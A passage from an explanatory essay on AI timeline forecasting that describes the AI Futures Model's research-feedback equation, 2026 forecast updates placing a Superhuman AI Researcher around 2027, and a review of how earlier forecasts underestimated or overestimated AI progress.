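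The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines effective compute with a feedback loop from AI research. It predicts milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model represents algorithmic progress with a single software efficiency, S, which grows like this:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The constant β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and in this equation r is 1/β. Research effort is the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by its research taste, meaning its skill in choosing and interpreting them. AI systems gain research taste as effective compute grows, and they replace the human researchers they surpass. At first they replace only the weakest, so the effect is small, but it grows once AI has better taste than most of the researchers. Better software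 raises effective compute, which improves the AI's taste further.

Because S is one continuous quantity, the equation has no separate term for jumps or for gains that depend on the size of a training run. Forecasters can account for these only indirectly, through the parameters they choose.

The forecasts also depend on how much effective compute each milestone requires. The original model used METR's time horizon to set this requirement for the Automated Coder. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

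In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI) as other ways to set the requirement. They assume that the uplift's excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. Using coding uplift avoids having to decide what length of task corresponds to full automation, but it relies on good measurements of engineers' productivity.

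METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and converted this estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

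They kept the model's equations and parameter ranges but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the new estimate. They then forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping futures with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
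| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's research automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of engineers' reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the update's authors now expect this milestone in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

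The February date is the least secure in the table because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the model's estimate of the speedup was too low because its equations are wrong, the retained simulations may also be wrong about the following months. Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, which moved the forecast later. They considered several explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

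The 1.7-fold speedup is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Attributing 80% of that to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives a speedup from AI of about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. Whether AI caused the acceleration matters as much as its size, since a new training method can also accelerate progress for a while. In the jump example, a year with one jump brings 22 points instead of the average 14, a 1.6-fold acceleration without any feedback from AI to research. Extending that acceleration into the next year would be a mistake, but it would be reasonable if AI were speeding up the research.

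### How recent extrapolations have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own extrapolations of existing trends were also too low. For example, Todd projected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September.

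Scores rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range, so a gap of 62 percentage points can make the difference in capability look larger than it is. If FrontierMath had a slope of 3, like the earlier invented benchmarks, the two scores would be 1.2 units of capability apart, or about two years of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured. A forecast can therefore miss a benchmark score by a wide margin even if no task was impossible for older methods.

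Most forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast from 2025, overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a slowdown, and to give wider ranges than a fitted trend gives. They don't show that unlocks caused the underestimates, because faster growth in compute, better data, more reinforcement learning or AI assistance with research could have produced the same errors. The forecasts also cover the same 18 months, so a single unexpected acceleration could have made nearly all of them too low. In the jump example, even someone who knew the true average rate would underestimate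 progress in 53% of 18-month periods and overestimate it in the rest.
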